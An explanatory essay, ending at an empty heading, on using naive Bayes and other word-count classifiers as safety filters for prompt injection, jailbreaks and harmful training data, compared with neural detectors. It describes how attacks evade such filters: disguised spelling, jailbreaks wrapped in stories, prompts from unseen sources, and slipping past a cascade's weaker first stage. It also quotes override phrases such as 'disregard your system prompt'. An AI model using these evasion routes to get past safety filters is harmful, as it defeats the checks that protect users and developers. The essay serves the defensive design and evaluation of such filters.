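Biologists can identify the bacteria in a sample of soil or seawater by reading one gene, 16S rRNA, which all bacteria have in slightly different versions. The Ribosomal Database Project (RDP) classifier identifies the bacterium that each fragment of the gene, or read, came from. Unlike the tools that screen DNA orders, it does not assess whether a sequence is dangerous.

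It treats a read as a text and every eight-letter sequence in the read as a term. DNA has four letters, so there are 4⁸, or 65,536, possible terms. A read of 250 letters contains 243 of them, each sharing seven letters with the next. The model computes how probable these terms are in each genus, a group of closely related species, and picks the genus with the highest score.

Lan, Wang and colleagues (2012), in *Using the RDP Classifier to Predict Taxonomic Novelty*, tested the classifier with 8,422 gene sequences from 1,712 genera. Training took 13 seconds on an ordinary computer. For genera in the database, the classifier named the genus correctly for 90.3% of 100-letter reads, 98.1% of 250-letter reads and 99.4% of 500-letter reads.

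These conditions were favorable because the training data included the full sequences from which the reads came. In *Deep learning models for bacteria taxonomic classification of metagenomic data*, Fiannaca, La Paglia and colleagues (2018) used simulated reads of about 250 letters with the kinds of errors that sequencing machines make. The RDP classifier named the right genus for 83.8% of the reads from one part of the gene, compared with 91.3% for two neural networks.

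A harder problem is that many bacteria belong to genera that nobody has yet described. In soil, about 95% of organisms may be new to the database. The classifier compares each read only with the genera in its database, so it gives a read from any other genus the name of the best match among them. The score is a poor warning of this error because the classifier double-counts evidence.

The RDP classifier therefore has a separate check called a bootstrap. It draws a random eighth of the read's terms, reclassifies the read from these alone, and repeats this 100 times. If 96 of the 100 draws lead to the original genus, the confidence is 96%. A read from a known genus should get the same name from almost any selection of its terms, but the name is more likely to change for a read from an unknown genus, which may resemble one known genus in some places and another elsewhere.

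Lan and colleagues chose a confidence threshold for each read length and treated reads below it as coming from unknown genera:

| Read length | Threshold | Reads from known genera accepted | Reads from unknown genera detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 letters | 75.4% | 48.5% | 86.0% |
| 250 letters | 96.4% | 55.4% | 93.3% |
| 500 letters | 99.6% | 64.2% | 92.9% |

At 250 letters the check detects nearly all the unknown genera but also rejects 44.6% of the reads from known ones. Its usefulness depends on how many of the sample's reads come from unknown genera. In the test, about 15% did. Out of 1,000 reads in that proportion, the check would reject about 140 from unknown genera and 379 from known ones, so only 27% of its rejections would be correct. If 95% of the reads were from unknown genera, as they might be in soil, about 98% of the rejections would be correct.

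Results on real soil from the Amazon are harder to interpret. With half the database, the classifier assigned 757 reads to the genus *Conexibacter*, but only 7 passed the check. When Lan and colleagues doubled the database, the classifier still assigned 646 reads to *Conexibacter*. Either the check had wrongly rejected hundreds of reads, or those reads came from genera also missing from the larger database. Nobody knew the correct labels, so the experiment can't show which explanation is right.

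About half of the genera in the database had only one sequence, and the check worked better when Lan and colleagues limited the database to genera with at least ten. Recounting to include more examples takes seconds, but somebody first has to find, sequence and name the new bacteria.

### Harms that nobody counted

Like the RDP classifier, the Leeds program gave probabilities that always added up to 1, even when a patient's disease was not one of the seven on its list. Eight of the 304 patients, or 2.6%, had such conditions, including bleeding ovarian cysts, and the program could not have diagnosed any of them. In the worldwide sample, 17.3% of patients had a cause outside the seven, so no program limited to that list could have been right more than 82.7% of the time. Hasman reports that attempts to add gynecological disorders and indigestion made the program less accurate, and that de Dombal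 concluded that each system should deal with a single clinical problem. A doctor then has to decide whether the system applies to a patient.

A filter that separates harmful from harmless texts can also have this problem, even though every text is one or the other, because its harmful class contains only the kinds of harm in the training examples. Suppose these cover weapons and fraud, and someone asks how to follow a former partner's phone without being noticed. "Phone", "partner" and "follow" probably occurred mostly in harmless messages, so the filter would give the request a low score. The share of unseen words would not reveal the problem, since all the words are familiar.

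The bootstrap would probably not help either. It detects texts whose parts point to different categories, but almost any selection of words from this request would point to the harmless class. The filter would make the same mistake 100 times out of 100, giving a confidence score of 100%. To find and fix such a gap, somebody has to read requests the filter has passed, recognize a harm the developers did not think of, and label enough examples of it for the next count.

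## Accuracy compared with neural classifiers

Whether a naive Bayes filter is accurate enough to use depends partly on how many labeled examples the developer has. In *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, Ng and Jordan (2001) compared naive Bayes with logistic regression. Naive Bayes often came close to its own final error rate with far fewer examples than logistic regression needed, but logistic regression had the lower final error rate.

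### Why naive Bayes learns quickly and then levels off

Naive Bayes learns quickly because it estimates each term's probability separately. A few hundred threats are enough to show roughly how common "school" is in threats, however many other words the vocabulary contains. Logistic regression fits all its weights together. With many terms and few texts, many sets of weights fit the training data equally well, and some work badly on new texts. In Ng and Jordan's analysis, the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of terms for naive Bayes, and in proportion to the number of terms for logistic regression. Enlarging the vocabulary from 1,000 terms to 100,000 would require about two thirds more examples for naive Bayes and about a hundred times as many for logistic regression.

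Naive Bayes's accuracy levels off as training data grows because more data doesn't make the independence assumption true. Even after a million messages, it still double-counts evidence from words that tend to appear together, while logistic regression learns to split the evidence between them.

A developer can't tell from the theory at what training set size to switch models. Xue and Titterington ran their own experiments and simulations in *Comment on "On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers"* and doubted that the two phases are reliably distinct. The safest course is to train both models and compare them.

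Harmful examples are usually scarce, which should favor naive Bayes over logistic regression. Scarcity is less of an advantage against a neural classifier, because developers usually start with a language model already trained on a huge amount of unlabeled text and fine-tune it on the labeled examples. Sada and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model, DistilBERT, on training sets of different sizes. On product reviews and news topics, it overtook complement naive Bayes after only about 250 examples. On newsgroup posts, which have 20 possible labels and are often doubtfully labeled, it never matched naive Bayes.

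### News topics and product reviews

Sada and colleagues also compared naive Bayes with larger language models. They fine-tuned one of these, Qwen3-8B, on the same examples. The others received only a description of the task:

| Classifier | Product reviews (2 classes) | News topics (4 classes) | Newsgroups (20 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complement naive Bayes | 88.2% | 89.1% | 71.2% |
| Logistic regression | 88.7% | 88.4% | 67.3% |
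| DistilBERT, fine-tuned | 93.5% | 90.6% | 67.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 97.2% | 93.3% | 76.3% |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion parameters, no examples | 97.8% | 89.0% | 71.8% |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion parameters, no examples | 98.0% | 84.8% | 66.4% |

On news topics, naive Bayes did as well as one language model given no examples and better than another nearly 15 times as large. The tie is approximate because the language models classified a sample of 500 articles, which leaves a margin of error of almost three percentage points. In another experiment in the same paper, the smaller language model did better than naive Bayes, scoring 88.8% to its 85.6%.

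A developer who has enough labels to train naive Bayes could also use them to fine-tune a language model, so Qwen3-8B is the fairer comparison. It was more accurate than naive Bayes on all three tasks. Naive Bayes misclassified about 11 of every 100 news articles, and Qwen3-8B about 7. For reviews, naive Bayes misclassified about 12 of every 100, and Qwen3-8B about 3. Naive Bayes was faster, taking 0.03 milliseconds to classify a news article, compared with 42 milliseconds for Qwen3-8B.

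The large gap on reviews may have two causes. Whether a review is favorable depends a good deal on how its words combine, which naive Bayes mostly ignores. The reviews have also been public for years, so they may have been in the language models' training data. On another set of opinions, which was less likely to have been in that data, naive Bayes scored 81.7% and a language model given no examples scored 73.0%.

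Naive Bayes needed about 10,000 labeled examples to match the 27-billion-parameter model on the two topic tasks, and it never matched the model on the reviews. A team with only a few hundred examples of a new kind of harm would therefore probably do better by describing the harm to a language model.

### Jailbreaks from familiar sources

Sorting news is not a safety task, and the main comparisons on jailbreaks test other word-count classifiers instead of naive Bayes. Logistic regression is a reasonable stand-in, since the table above shows it within a percentage point of naive Bayes on reviews and news, and less accurate than naive Bayes on newsgroups.

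For *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), the team gathered 43,523 prompts from nine public collections, 55% of them harmful. They mixed the collections, trained on most of the prompts and tested on 5,924 others:

| Classifier | Input | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, fine-tuned | Text | 0.974 |
| LightGBM | Word and character counts | 0.968 |
| Linear support vector machine | Word counts | 0.964 |
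| DeBERTa-v3, fine-tuned | Text | 0.963 |
| Mamba-130M, fine-tuned | Text | 0.960 |

The best neural classifier made about 160 errors and LightGBM made 199, so counting words lost very little accuracy here. But LightGBM combined up to 2,000 decision trees, which nobody could read as a list of weights. The support vector machine has one weight per term, plus weights for eight other features such as length and the share of capital letters, and it did almost as well as LightGBM.

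Majhi and colleagues also trained logistic regression on smaller vocabularies, choosing the terms most strongly associated with one class. Its F1 was 0.962 with 20,000 terms, 0.935 with 500, and 0.896 with 100. A person can read and question every entry in a list of 100 terms, which is hardly possible with 20,000. On familiar prompts, a developer could therefore have a fully readable filter and lose less than seven points of F1.

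The readable model did much worse in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues, 2025). The team used 1,483 jailbreaks and 13,735 ordinary prompts from earlier collections, and repeated the training 30 times with different splits of the data:

| Classifier | Input | Accuracy | Jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | Text | 98.4% | 1.7% |
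| Extra trees | Word counts | 96.5% | 4.2% |
| LightGBM | Word counts | 94.7% | 6.6% |
| Logistic regression | Word counts | 88.7% | 15.1% |
| Logistic regression | BERT's numbers for the text | 83.8% | 18.9% |

Logistic regression on word counts missed almost nine times as many jailbreaks as BERT, a neural network with 110 million parameters. Part of the reason may be that Hawkins and colleagues varied the prompts by translating them into Spanish and back and by replacing words with synonyms. Both changes make exact words less useful for classification. As the last row shows, BERT did well only when the team fine-tuned the whole network for the task, so neural features alone don't guarantee an advantage.

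### The choice of harmless examples

*Detecting Prompt Injection Attacks Against Application Using Classifiers* (Shaheer, Hamid and colleagues, 2025) compares multinomial naive Bayes with several other classifiers, including an LSTM, a neural network that processes the words of a text in order. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker writes text that overrides the instructions a developer has given to a language model.

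Shaheer and colleagues took their attacks from HackAPrompt, a 2023 competition whose entrants tried to make language models produce the phrase "I have been PWNED". They replaced "PWNED" with random strings so that a classifier couldn't identify the attacks by that word. They took an equal number of harmless texts from SQuAD, a collection of Wikipedia passages with questions, and split the passages into sentences. They reasoned that applications often receive plain information to work on, and that such sentences don't try to change what the application does.

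The harmless examples in the test are sentences of encyclopedia prose, which is realistic for a tool that only summarizes documents. But most applications also receive requests, and the test contains no harmless requests. The most frequent words in the attacks included "please", "translate", "respond" and "instructions", while "first" and "also" were common in the harmless sentences. A classifier could score well just by telling commands from encyclopedia prose. It might then flag a harmless request such as "Please translate these instructions", and the test would not detect this error.

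The flaw affects the LSTM as much as naive Bayes, so the test is a poor guide to which would work better on real traffic. An LSTM is also a weak baseline. In jailbreak tests by Hawkins and colleagues, a similar network reached 84.3% accuracy, lower than any of the classifiers that used word counts.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, used a better harmless class, made mostly of questions and instructions that people might give a chatbot. They trained three detectors of prompt injection on 27,093 prompts and tested them on 3,918. Logistic regression on single words and word pairs had an F1 of 0.966, compared with 0.983 for DistilBERT and 0.988 for DeBERTa. The difference in false flags was larger, with logistic regression flagging 5.1% of the harmless prompts and DeBERTa only 1.2%. At those rates, logistic regression would wrongly flag about four times as many prompts as DeBERTa on live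 traffic, where almost everything is harmless.

Even this test may have been too easy. The language model GPT-4o-mini had rewritten every harmless prompt but only some of the attacks, so the detectors could have learned to recognize its style. It had also generated about a quarter of the test prompts as variations on a few attacks and templates. Without those generated prompts, F1 fell to 0.947 for logistic regression and 0.983 for DeBERTa, and the gap between them grew by more than half.

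### Harmless talk about security

People who write about attacks use the same words as attackers. Shire and Kim tested this with 1,472 harmless prompts about subjects such as system prompts, which are the standing instructions a developer gives a model, and defenses against injection. They selected 872 of them by topic from public collections and wrote the other 600 themselves. The detectors flagged these shares:

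| Detector | Ordinary harmless prompts | Security prompts from public collections | Security prompts written for the test | All security prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 5.1% | 46% | 33% | 41% |
| DistilBERT | 2.5% | 46% | 48% | 47% |
| DeBERTa | 1.2% | 31% | 48% | 38% |

DeBERTa's large advantage on ordinary prompts almost disappears on these prompts, which discuss prompt injection. A second annotator, who didn't know the original labels, checked 200 of them and agreed on 199 about whether they were harmless, so bad labels can't explain the result. Few users discuss prompt injection, so the figures don't predict how often a filter would err in normal use, but they matter a great deal for a company whose customers are programmers or security staff.

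Moving the threshold didn't solve the problem. Shire and Kim tried the whole range, and no detector reached an F1 of at least 0.95 while flagging no more than 10% of the security prompts from public collections. The lowest rate at that F1 was 24% for logistic regression and an average of 23% for DeBERTa, so the neural network was hardly better on this measure.

The logistic regression's weights show why it gives some harmless security prompts a high attack probability. "Disregard", "system", "instructions" and "hidden" are among the terms that count most strongly toward an attack. Words for overriding instructions, such as "disregard", occur in 23% of the harmless security prompts from public collections. A request to explain why "disregard your system prompt" is a risky phrase got an attack probability of 0.72, and a request for help with a system prompt that resists hijacking got 0.85.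 Shire and Kim suspect that the neural detectors rely on similar associations, but they couldn't read this from the networks and didn't test it.

More training examples only partly helped the neural detectors. After Shire and Kim added 419 harmless security prompts of the kind they had written, DeBERTa flagged 0.1% of their written test prompts instead of 48%, but its rate on prompts from public collections stayed at 31%. They didn't try this with logistic regression. In naive Bayes, the added prompts would lower the weight of "disregard" in every text, including real attacks, so the filter would probably miss more attacks. It could distinguish harmless uses of "disregard" from attacks only by other words, such as "explain" or "risky".

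The neural detectors' thresholds were also less predictable. Shire and Kim trained each detector with five random seeds and chose the threshold that gave the best F1 on a separate set of prompts. For logistic regression, the threshold was always 0.518 because all five runs produced the same model. For DeBERTa, it ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. The five DeBERTa models had almost identical F1 scores, so this variation doesn't indicate poor accuracy. But an operator who retrains the network can't keep the old threshold, and an auditor can't judge whether a threshold of 0.9 is strict without testing that particular model.

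### Prompts from sources left out of training

Most of these tests draw their training and test prompts from the same collections, so a classifier can score well by recognizing which collection a prompt came from. If every email in the data comes from a harmless archive, the classifier learns to treat email formatting as a sign of harmlessness and may miss an attack hidden in an email.

Leave-one-dataset-out testing removes this shortcut. The developer trains on all collections but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each collection. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) did this with 18 collections holding 105,000 prompts, using logistic regression on the activations of Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters. In an ordinary test, the classifier's AUROC was 0.996, meaning it ranked a harmless prompt above a harmful one in 4 of every 1,000 pairs. With whole collections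 left out, the AUROC was 0.912, or 88 wrong pairs in every 1,000. Accuracy on individual collections was 1 to 25 percentage points lower than in the ordinary test.

Fomin also trained a classifier to identify which collection a prompt came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time. This makes the shortcut of labeling prompts by their source easy to learn, especially since 11 of the collections were entirely harmful or entirely harmless. Neural features therefore don't prevent a classifier from learning the source.

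Classifiers that use only words can fare much worse. Majhi and colleagues trained on four of their nine collections and tested on the other five. The numbers of wrong flags below follow from their published rates:

| Classifier | F1 | Harmful prompts caught, of 3,196 | Harmless prompts flagged, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest on word and character counts | 0.114 | 6% | 0 |
| LightGBM on word and character counts | 0.412 | 26% | 3 |
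| Support vector machine on word counts | 0.424 | 27% | 7 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.645 | 48% | about 19 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.795 | 66% | about 21 |
| Flagging everything | 0.985 | 100% | 100 |

F1 is nearly useless here because 97% of the test prompts are harmful, so a filter that flags everything (last row) has a higher F1 than every classifier in the table. The other two columns show that the neural classifiers caught about twice as many harmful prompts but also flagged several times as many harmless ones. Some of their advantage may come from flagging more prompts overall, and 100 harmless prompts are too few to tell how much.

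Even so, a filter that misses nearly three quarters of harmful prompts is of little use. Differences between the collections help explain the failure. Many known jailbreaks wrap a request in a long story or a set of false rules, and a classifier can recognize the wrapping. AdvBench, one of the collections left out, contains plain requests, such as one for ways to obtain and use guns illegally, so a classifier that has learned to look for "pretend" and "ignore" finds neither. Using more words didn't help, since logistic regression had an F1 of 0.347 with 100 terms and 0.303 with 20,000.

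The same paper reports two much better results, but they are less impressive than they look. Gemma scored 0.997 on these prompts, but its training data was a random sample from all nine collections and probably included many of the test prompts. Mamba scored 0.981, but it also seems to have trained on all nine collections, and it flagged 42 of the 100 harmless prompts.

A milder test leaves out one type of attack from training instead of a whole collection. Hawkins and colleagues did this for five types of jailbreak, and BERT missed 0% to 8% of the prompts of the type left out. It did worst on prompts that make a moral argument for breaking the rules, which least resemble the other types. They didn't run this test on the classifiers that use word counts.

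Leave-one-dataset-out testing is easy with naive Bayes. A developer who keeps a separate table of counts for each dataset can subtract one table from the total, apply the smoothing formula and test the classifier on the dataset left out. Repeating this for 18 datasets takes 18 subtractions, whereas a neural classifier needs 18 rounds of fine-tuning. An auditor with the tables and the texts could run all 18 tests in an afternoon.

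### Disguised spelling

Majhi and colleagues also disguised their prompts by replacing letters with similar-looking digits and symbols, misspelling some words and inserting invisible characters. On the disguised prompts, LightGBM had an F1 of 0.948 and a support vector machine using character sequences had 0.933. The larger neural networks, Gemma and DeBERTa, had 0.687 and 0.684.

However, in other experiments in the same paper, LightGBM had an F1 of just 0.35 on disguised prompts. The most likely explanation is that it was trained on disguised text when it scored higher and on clean text when it scored lower. If so, the wide margin reflects the training data more than the type of classifier. Mamba, whose training data also included disguised prompts, scored 0.927, close to LightGBM's higher score.

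Shire and Kim offer a more even comparison, because all their detectors were trained on disguised attacks. Logistic regression caught 96.5% of 405 disguised attacks, and DeBERTa caught 98.7%. A naive Bayes filter would need similar preparation. Its developer could add disguised copies of the harmful examples before counting, or have a program undo common substitutions and delete invisible characters before scoring, but neither method would help against a disguise that nobody anticipated.

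### Filters on training data

There is even less published evidence about naive Bayes as a filter for training data. When Chen and colleagues compared ways to find weapons-related documents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions had the best F1, at 0.96, and a much smaller fine-tuned model had 0.94. The method they tested that was most similar to naive Bayes was FastText. They give no number for it in the text and say only that the two language models ranked highest.

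Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the harmless test documents as answers to ordinary chemistry and biology questions, and a version without the usual refusals wrote the harmful ones as answers to questions about dangerous topics. Chen and colleagues then tried the filters on real training data and measured the resulting language models' knowledge.

The ranking on generated text didn't hold up when the filters were applied to training data. Filtering with the small fine-tuned classifier alone lowered the trained model's accuracy on dangerous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would give 25%, without a significant loss on harmless subjects. Adding Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a second step made the filter worse, since the resulting model did slightly better on dangerous questions than one trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suggest that real documents differ too much from the generated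 ones. A difference of 0.02 in F1 on generated text is therefore a weak reason to choose one filter over another, and a similarly small deficit would be a weak reason to reject naive Bayes.

The fine-tuned neural classifier was also tested with a list of names associated with such weapons, so that either could remove a document. Adding the list did not consistently improve accuracy, perhaps because the classifier already caught most of the documents that the list matched. A readable list may still be useful to an auditor.

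### How the gap varies with the task

The accuracy lost by counting words depends heavily on what the filter has to find. Majhi and colleagues tested three other tasks, again with familiar sources:

| Task | Support vector machine on word and character counts | LightGBM | Gemma-2-2B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 0.989 | 0.990 | 0.997 |
| Hate speech | 0.838 | 0.872 | 0.915 |
| Toxic comments | 0.603 | not comparable | 0.600 |

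Personal data is the easiest case, since logistic regression with only 100 terms reached 0.988. Detecting hate speech depends more on knowing who is saying what about whom, and the readable model was almost eight points behind on that task.

The support vector machine and Gemma tied on toxic comments but made opposite kinds of error. The support vector machine caught 50% of the toxic comments, and 77% of its flags were correct. Gemma caught 93%, but 44% of its flags were correct. An operator more concerned about missing toxic comments would prefer Gemma, and one more concerned about wrong flags would prefer the support vector machine, though a different threshold could reverse these preferences.

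Naive Bayes is most promising when particular words or strings identify harmful text and the filter will be used on the same kinds of text it was trained on. For jailbreaks from known collections, a readable model may score only a point or two lower on F1 than a neural classifier, although Hawkins and colleagues found that the gap can be much larger. A fine-tuned neural classifier is clearly better when harm depends on how words combine. Both types misclassify harmless discussion of security to a similar degree.

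Text from new sources is the greatest risk for a word-based filter, and real users keep producing it. A developer who proposes naive Bayes for requests to a language model should test it on collections left out of training, with thousands of ordinary requests as the harmless class. None of these studies tested naive Bayes this way, even though it would take the least compute of all the classifiers to test.

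## Setting thresholds and combining classifiers when harm is rare

Slightly more than half the prompts in the main tests by Majhi and colleagues and by Shire and Kim were attacks, but live traffic may contain one harmful message in 10,000, or fewer. A filter moved from these tests to live traffic can keep its weights, but it needs a new constant and a threshold that reflects how harmful each kind of error is. It often needs a second classifier too.

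### Correcting the prior odds

In the toy model, a message with "detonate" and "school" has a 0.957 probability of being a threat. The two words multiply the odds by 200, and the prior odds are 1 to 9, so the final odds are 200 to 9. If only one message in 10,000 is a threat, the prior odds are 1 to 9,999. With the same two words, the final odds are then 200 to 9,999, or a probability of about 0.02.

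Only the first line of the ledger changes, from −2.20 to −9.21, which lowers the score from 3.10 to −3.91. Every other message's score also falls by 7.01, so the ranking of messages stays the same. An operator who lowered the threshold by 7.01 as well would flag the same messages as before.

The new constant corrects for the rarity of threats but not for double counting. An operator can correct the earlier calibration table, which allows for double counting on average, in the same way. Each range of scores multiplies the odds by a fixed factor:

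| Score before correction | Factor for the odds | Share of threats if 10% of messages are threats | Share if 1 in 10,000 is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below −2 | 0.09 | 1% | 0.0009% |
| −2 to 2 | 2.25 | 20% | 0.02% |
| 2 to 6 | 13.5 | 60% | 0.13% |
| Above 6 | 81 | 90% | 0.8% |

Even in the top range, fewer than one message in 100 is now a threat.

The operator has to estimate the base rate. At one threat in 10,000, reviewers would have to label about 30,000 random messages to have a 95% chance of finding one. Estimating the rate from the number of flags is quicker but unreliable. A filter with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate would flag 1.0094% of this traffic, and nearly all of those flags would be false positives. If the true false positive rate were 1.01%, an operator who assumed 1% would estimate twice as many threats as there are.

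### Precision at realistic base rates

Suppose a filter screens 1,000,000 messages, 100 of them harmful, and has 95% recall:

| False positive rate | Harmful messages flagged | Harmless messages flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.05% | 95 | 500 | 16% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% |

Better recall hardly helps. If the filter in the first row caught all 100 harmful messages, its precision would still be only 1%. The reason is Bayes' rule with the flag itself as the evidence:

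odds that a flag is right = prior odds × recall ÷ false positive rate

Recall can't exceed 1, so most flags are wrong unless the false positive rate is about as low as the base rate.

Shire and Kim did this calculation for their two neural detectors of prompt injection:

| Share of prompts that are attacks | Precision of DeBERTa | Precision of DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.893 | 0.813 |
| 1% | 0.431 | 0.284 |
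| 0.1% | 0.070 | 0.038 |

DeBERTa had an F1 of 0.988 in the ordinary test, but when one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, 93% of its flags are wrong. At that base rate, the error rates of the word-based logistic regression imply that about 98% of its flags would be wrong.

These figures hold only if harmless traffic resembles the ordinary test prompts. If one harmless message in 1,000 discussed prompt injection and the filter flagged 38% of those, as DeBERTa did, they alone would add 0.038 percentage points to the false positive rate. An operator aiming for a rate of 0.05% would then have little room for other false positives.

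Better calibration doesn't remove these wrong flags. Shire and Kim recalibrated DeBERTa by dividing its scores by a constant of about 2, which roughly halved the gap between predicted and observed frequencies. The share of harmless security prompts flagged stayed at 38%, because dividing a positive score by 2 leaves it positive. In one training run, DeBERTa gave 32% of these prompts an attack probability of at least 0.9, so a system that sends only uncertain cases for a second review would not have sent them.

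### Choosing a threshold from the costs of errors

Let p be the probability that a message is harmful. Letting it through has an expected cost of p times the cost of a miss. Flagging it has an expected cost of 1 − p times the cost of a wrong flag. Flagging is therefore the cheaper choice if

p ÷ (1 − p) > cost of a wrong flag ÷ cost of a miss

The left side is the odds that the message is harmful, and the score is the logarithm of those odds, so the best threshold is the logarithm of the cost ratio on the right. The base rate doesn't appear in this formula because the corrected score already includes it.

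| A miss is as bad as | Threshold | Probability at the threshold | Message with "detonate" and "school" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 wrong flag | 0 | 50% | passes |
| 10 wrong flags | −2.30 | 9% | passes |
| 100 wrong flags | −4.61 | 1% | flagged |
| 1,000 wrong flags | −6.91 | 0.1% | flagged |

The formula works only for calibrated scores. An operator without them can compare thresholds by counting errors on labeled messages and scaling the counts to the expected traffic. Suppose a low threshold gives 95% recall with a 1% false positive rate, and a high one gives 80% recall with a 0.05% false positive rate. On the million messages above, the low threshold catches 15 more harmful messages and wrongly flags 9,499 more harmless ones. It is better only if missing a harmful message is more than about 633 times as bad as flagging a harmless one.

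An auditor can also run the formula backward to work out how much worse a miss is than a wrong removal under a developer's threshold. O'Brien and colleagues set a threshold of 0.0105 for their neural network. If its probabilities were calibrated, that would mean they considered a miss about 94 times as bad as a wrong removal. But they chose the threshold because it removed about 5% of the documents in the final phase of training, not by weighing the two kinds of error. The best threshold for Shire and Kim's DeBERTa ranged from 0.01 to 0.904 depending on the random seed, so the same reasoning would give anything from a miss being 99 times as bad as a wrong flag to a wrong flag being 9 times as bad as a miss.

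No test can determine how to weigh the harm of a successful attack against the inconvenience of flagging people who did nothing wrong. That weighting also depends on what happens after a flag. If a flag only sends the message to another classifier, the user may never notice.

### How many test cases a claim needs

Suppose a filter misses a share m of harmful messages. The chance that it catches all n harmful messages in a test is (1 − m)ⁿ. To rule out a miss rate of m with 95% confidence, the test has to be large enough to bring that chance down to 5%:

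n = log 0.05 ÷ log(1 − m)

which is roughly 3 ÷ m. If the filter misses one message in the test, the auditor needs about 1.6 times as many:

| Claim | Harmful test cases, none missed | Harmful test cases, one missed |
|---|---|---|
| Misses at most 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Misses at most 1% | 299 | 473 |
| Misses at most 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

If one message in 10,000 is harmful, auditors would have to label about 3 million messages from live traffic to collect 299 harmful ones. They therefore rely on attacks that people or language models wrote for testing, and the result holds only for attacks of that kind. The formula also assumes independent test cases, so 300 variations on ten templates provide little more evidence than ten separate attacks.

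Harmless messages are easy to collect, but it takes many of them to show that a false positive rate is very low. Showing that the rate is at most 0.05% takes 5,990 harmless messages with none wrongly flagged. Shire and Kim's ordinary test had 1,848, so even with no wrong flags it would have shown only that the rate was below about 0.16%. An operator can get an upper limit without labels, because the false positive rate on live traffic can't be noticeably higher than the share of all traffic the filter flags.

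### Recall and false positives in combined designs

A count-based model can work alone, screen messages for a neural classifier, offer a second opinion beside it, or replace it when it fails. Suppose the count-based model has 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate, the neural classifier has 95% and 1%, and their errors are independent within each class. For the million messages with 100 harmful ones, the results are:

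| Design | Recall | Harmless messages flagged | Precision | Messages the neural classifier reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count-based model alone | 90% | 49,995 | 0.2% | none |
| Neural classifier alone | 95% | 9,999 | 0.9% | all |
| Cascade, both must flag | 85.5% | 500 | 15% | 5% |
| Parallel, either can flag | 99.5% | 59,494 | 0.2% | all |

In the cascade, both classifiers have to flag a harmful message, so recall is 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855. False positive rates multiply as well, which is why the cascade flags so few harmless messages. The cascade can't catch more than 90% of harmful messages, however good the neural classifier is, because only 90% reach it.

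Multiplying the rates assumes that the classifiers' results are independent within each class, as naive Bayes assumes for words. The cascade's recall would be 90% if the classifiers' misses overlapped as much as possible, and 85% if they never missed the same message. Its false positive rate could range from zero to 1%, and is probably well above the 0.05% in the table because harmless talk about security sets off both word-based and neural detectors.

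According to Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, the cost of a cascade is

cost of the first classifier + f × cost of the second

where f is the share of harmless messages that the first classifier sends on. Their task was to detect requests for help with biological weapons, and the best cascades reduced the cost more than tenfold without a significant loss of performance. Some cascades even did slightly better than the large classifier alone. Cunningham and colleagues think that the small classifier had cleared many messages that the large one would have wrongly flagged, and few that it would have rightly flagged. They caution that this may not hold against attackers, who need only convince the weaker classifier that a prompt is harmless to keep the stronger one from ever seeing it.

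Screening messages first with a count-based model saves very little money when the second classifier is a small neural network. Majhi and colleagues estimate that screening a million requests costs $0.17 with a support vector machine on word counts and $6.80 with Mamba, a neural network with 130 million parameters. In the example above, the count-based model clears about 950,000 messages, ten of them harmful. At Mamba's price, running the neural classifier on these too would cost about $6.50 and catch nine or ten more harmful messages. It would also wrongly flag about 9,500 more harmless ones, and avoiding those errors is a better reason to keep the first stage than saving compute. The compute matters more when the classifier is large. An earlier Anthropic system added about 23% to the compute needed to run the model it protected.

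### GuardChain and confident mistakes

GuardChain, the cascade that Majhi and colleagues built, checks each prompt against fixed text patterns, then runs LightGBM on word and character counts. LightGBM blocks the prompt if it estimates the attack probability to be above 0.65 and passes it if the estimate is below 0.35. Only prompts with estimates in between go to Mamba.

On prompts from familiar sources, only 1.9% reached Mamba, and the cascade's F1 was 0.911, well below the 0.968 of LightGBM alone. F1 had already dropped to 0.909 when Majhi and colleagues added the text patterns without Mamba. The patterns therefore probably blocked many harmless prompts, and no later stage could reverse those blocks. An auditor could find such a fault by reading the patterns and counting the prompts each one blocks.

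On prompts from new sources, the cascade failed for a different reason:

| Stages in use | Attacks caught, of 3,196 | Attacks missed | Harmless prompts flagged, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text patterns | 1 | 3,195 | 0 |
| Patterns and LightGBM | 889 | 2,307 | 3 |
| Patterns, LightGBM and Mamba | 1,286 | 1,910 | 7 |

Majhi and colleagues write that LightGBM passed 2,307 attacks (72.2%) with such high confidence that they never reached Mamba. By their own counts, this figure is too high, because Mamba caught 397 of those attacks and so must have received them. At most 1,910 attacks (59.8%) bypassed Mamba, and the whole cascade caught only 40%. Widening the range of scores treated as doubtful from 0.45–0.55 to 0.35–0.65 raised F1 from 0.478 to 0.573.

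A naive Bayes first stage with the same rule could do even worse, because a message made up of unseen words gets only the prior as its score. The corrected prior gives a probability of 0.0001, which looks like near certainty that the message is harmless. The developer should send on messages with a high share of unseen words, and also a random sample of the messages that the first stage clears, to find attacks that use familiar words. In the example with ten missed messages per million, a 1% sample would find only about one missed message for every ten million screened.

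The text patterns are the only part of GuardChain that people can read. If naive Bayes replaced LightGBM, an auditor could read the stages that make nearly all the decisions on familiar traffic. Those stages would control both kinds of error, because they both block and pass prompts.

### A word list before a neural classifier

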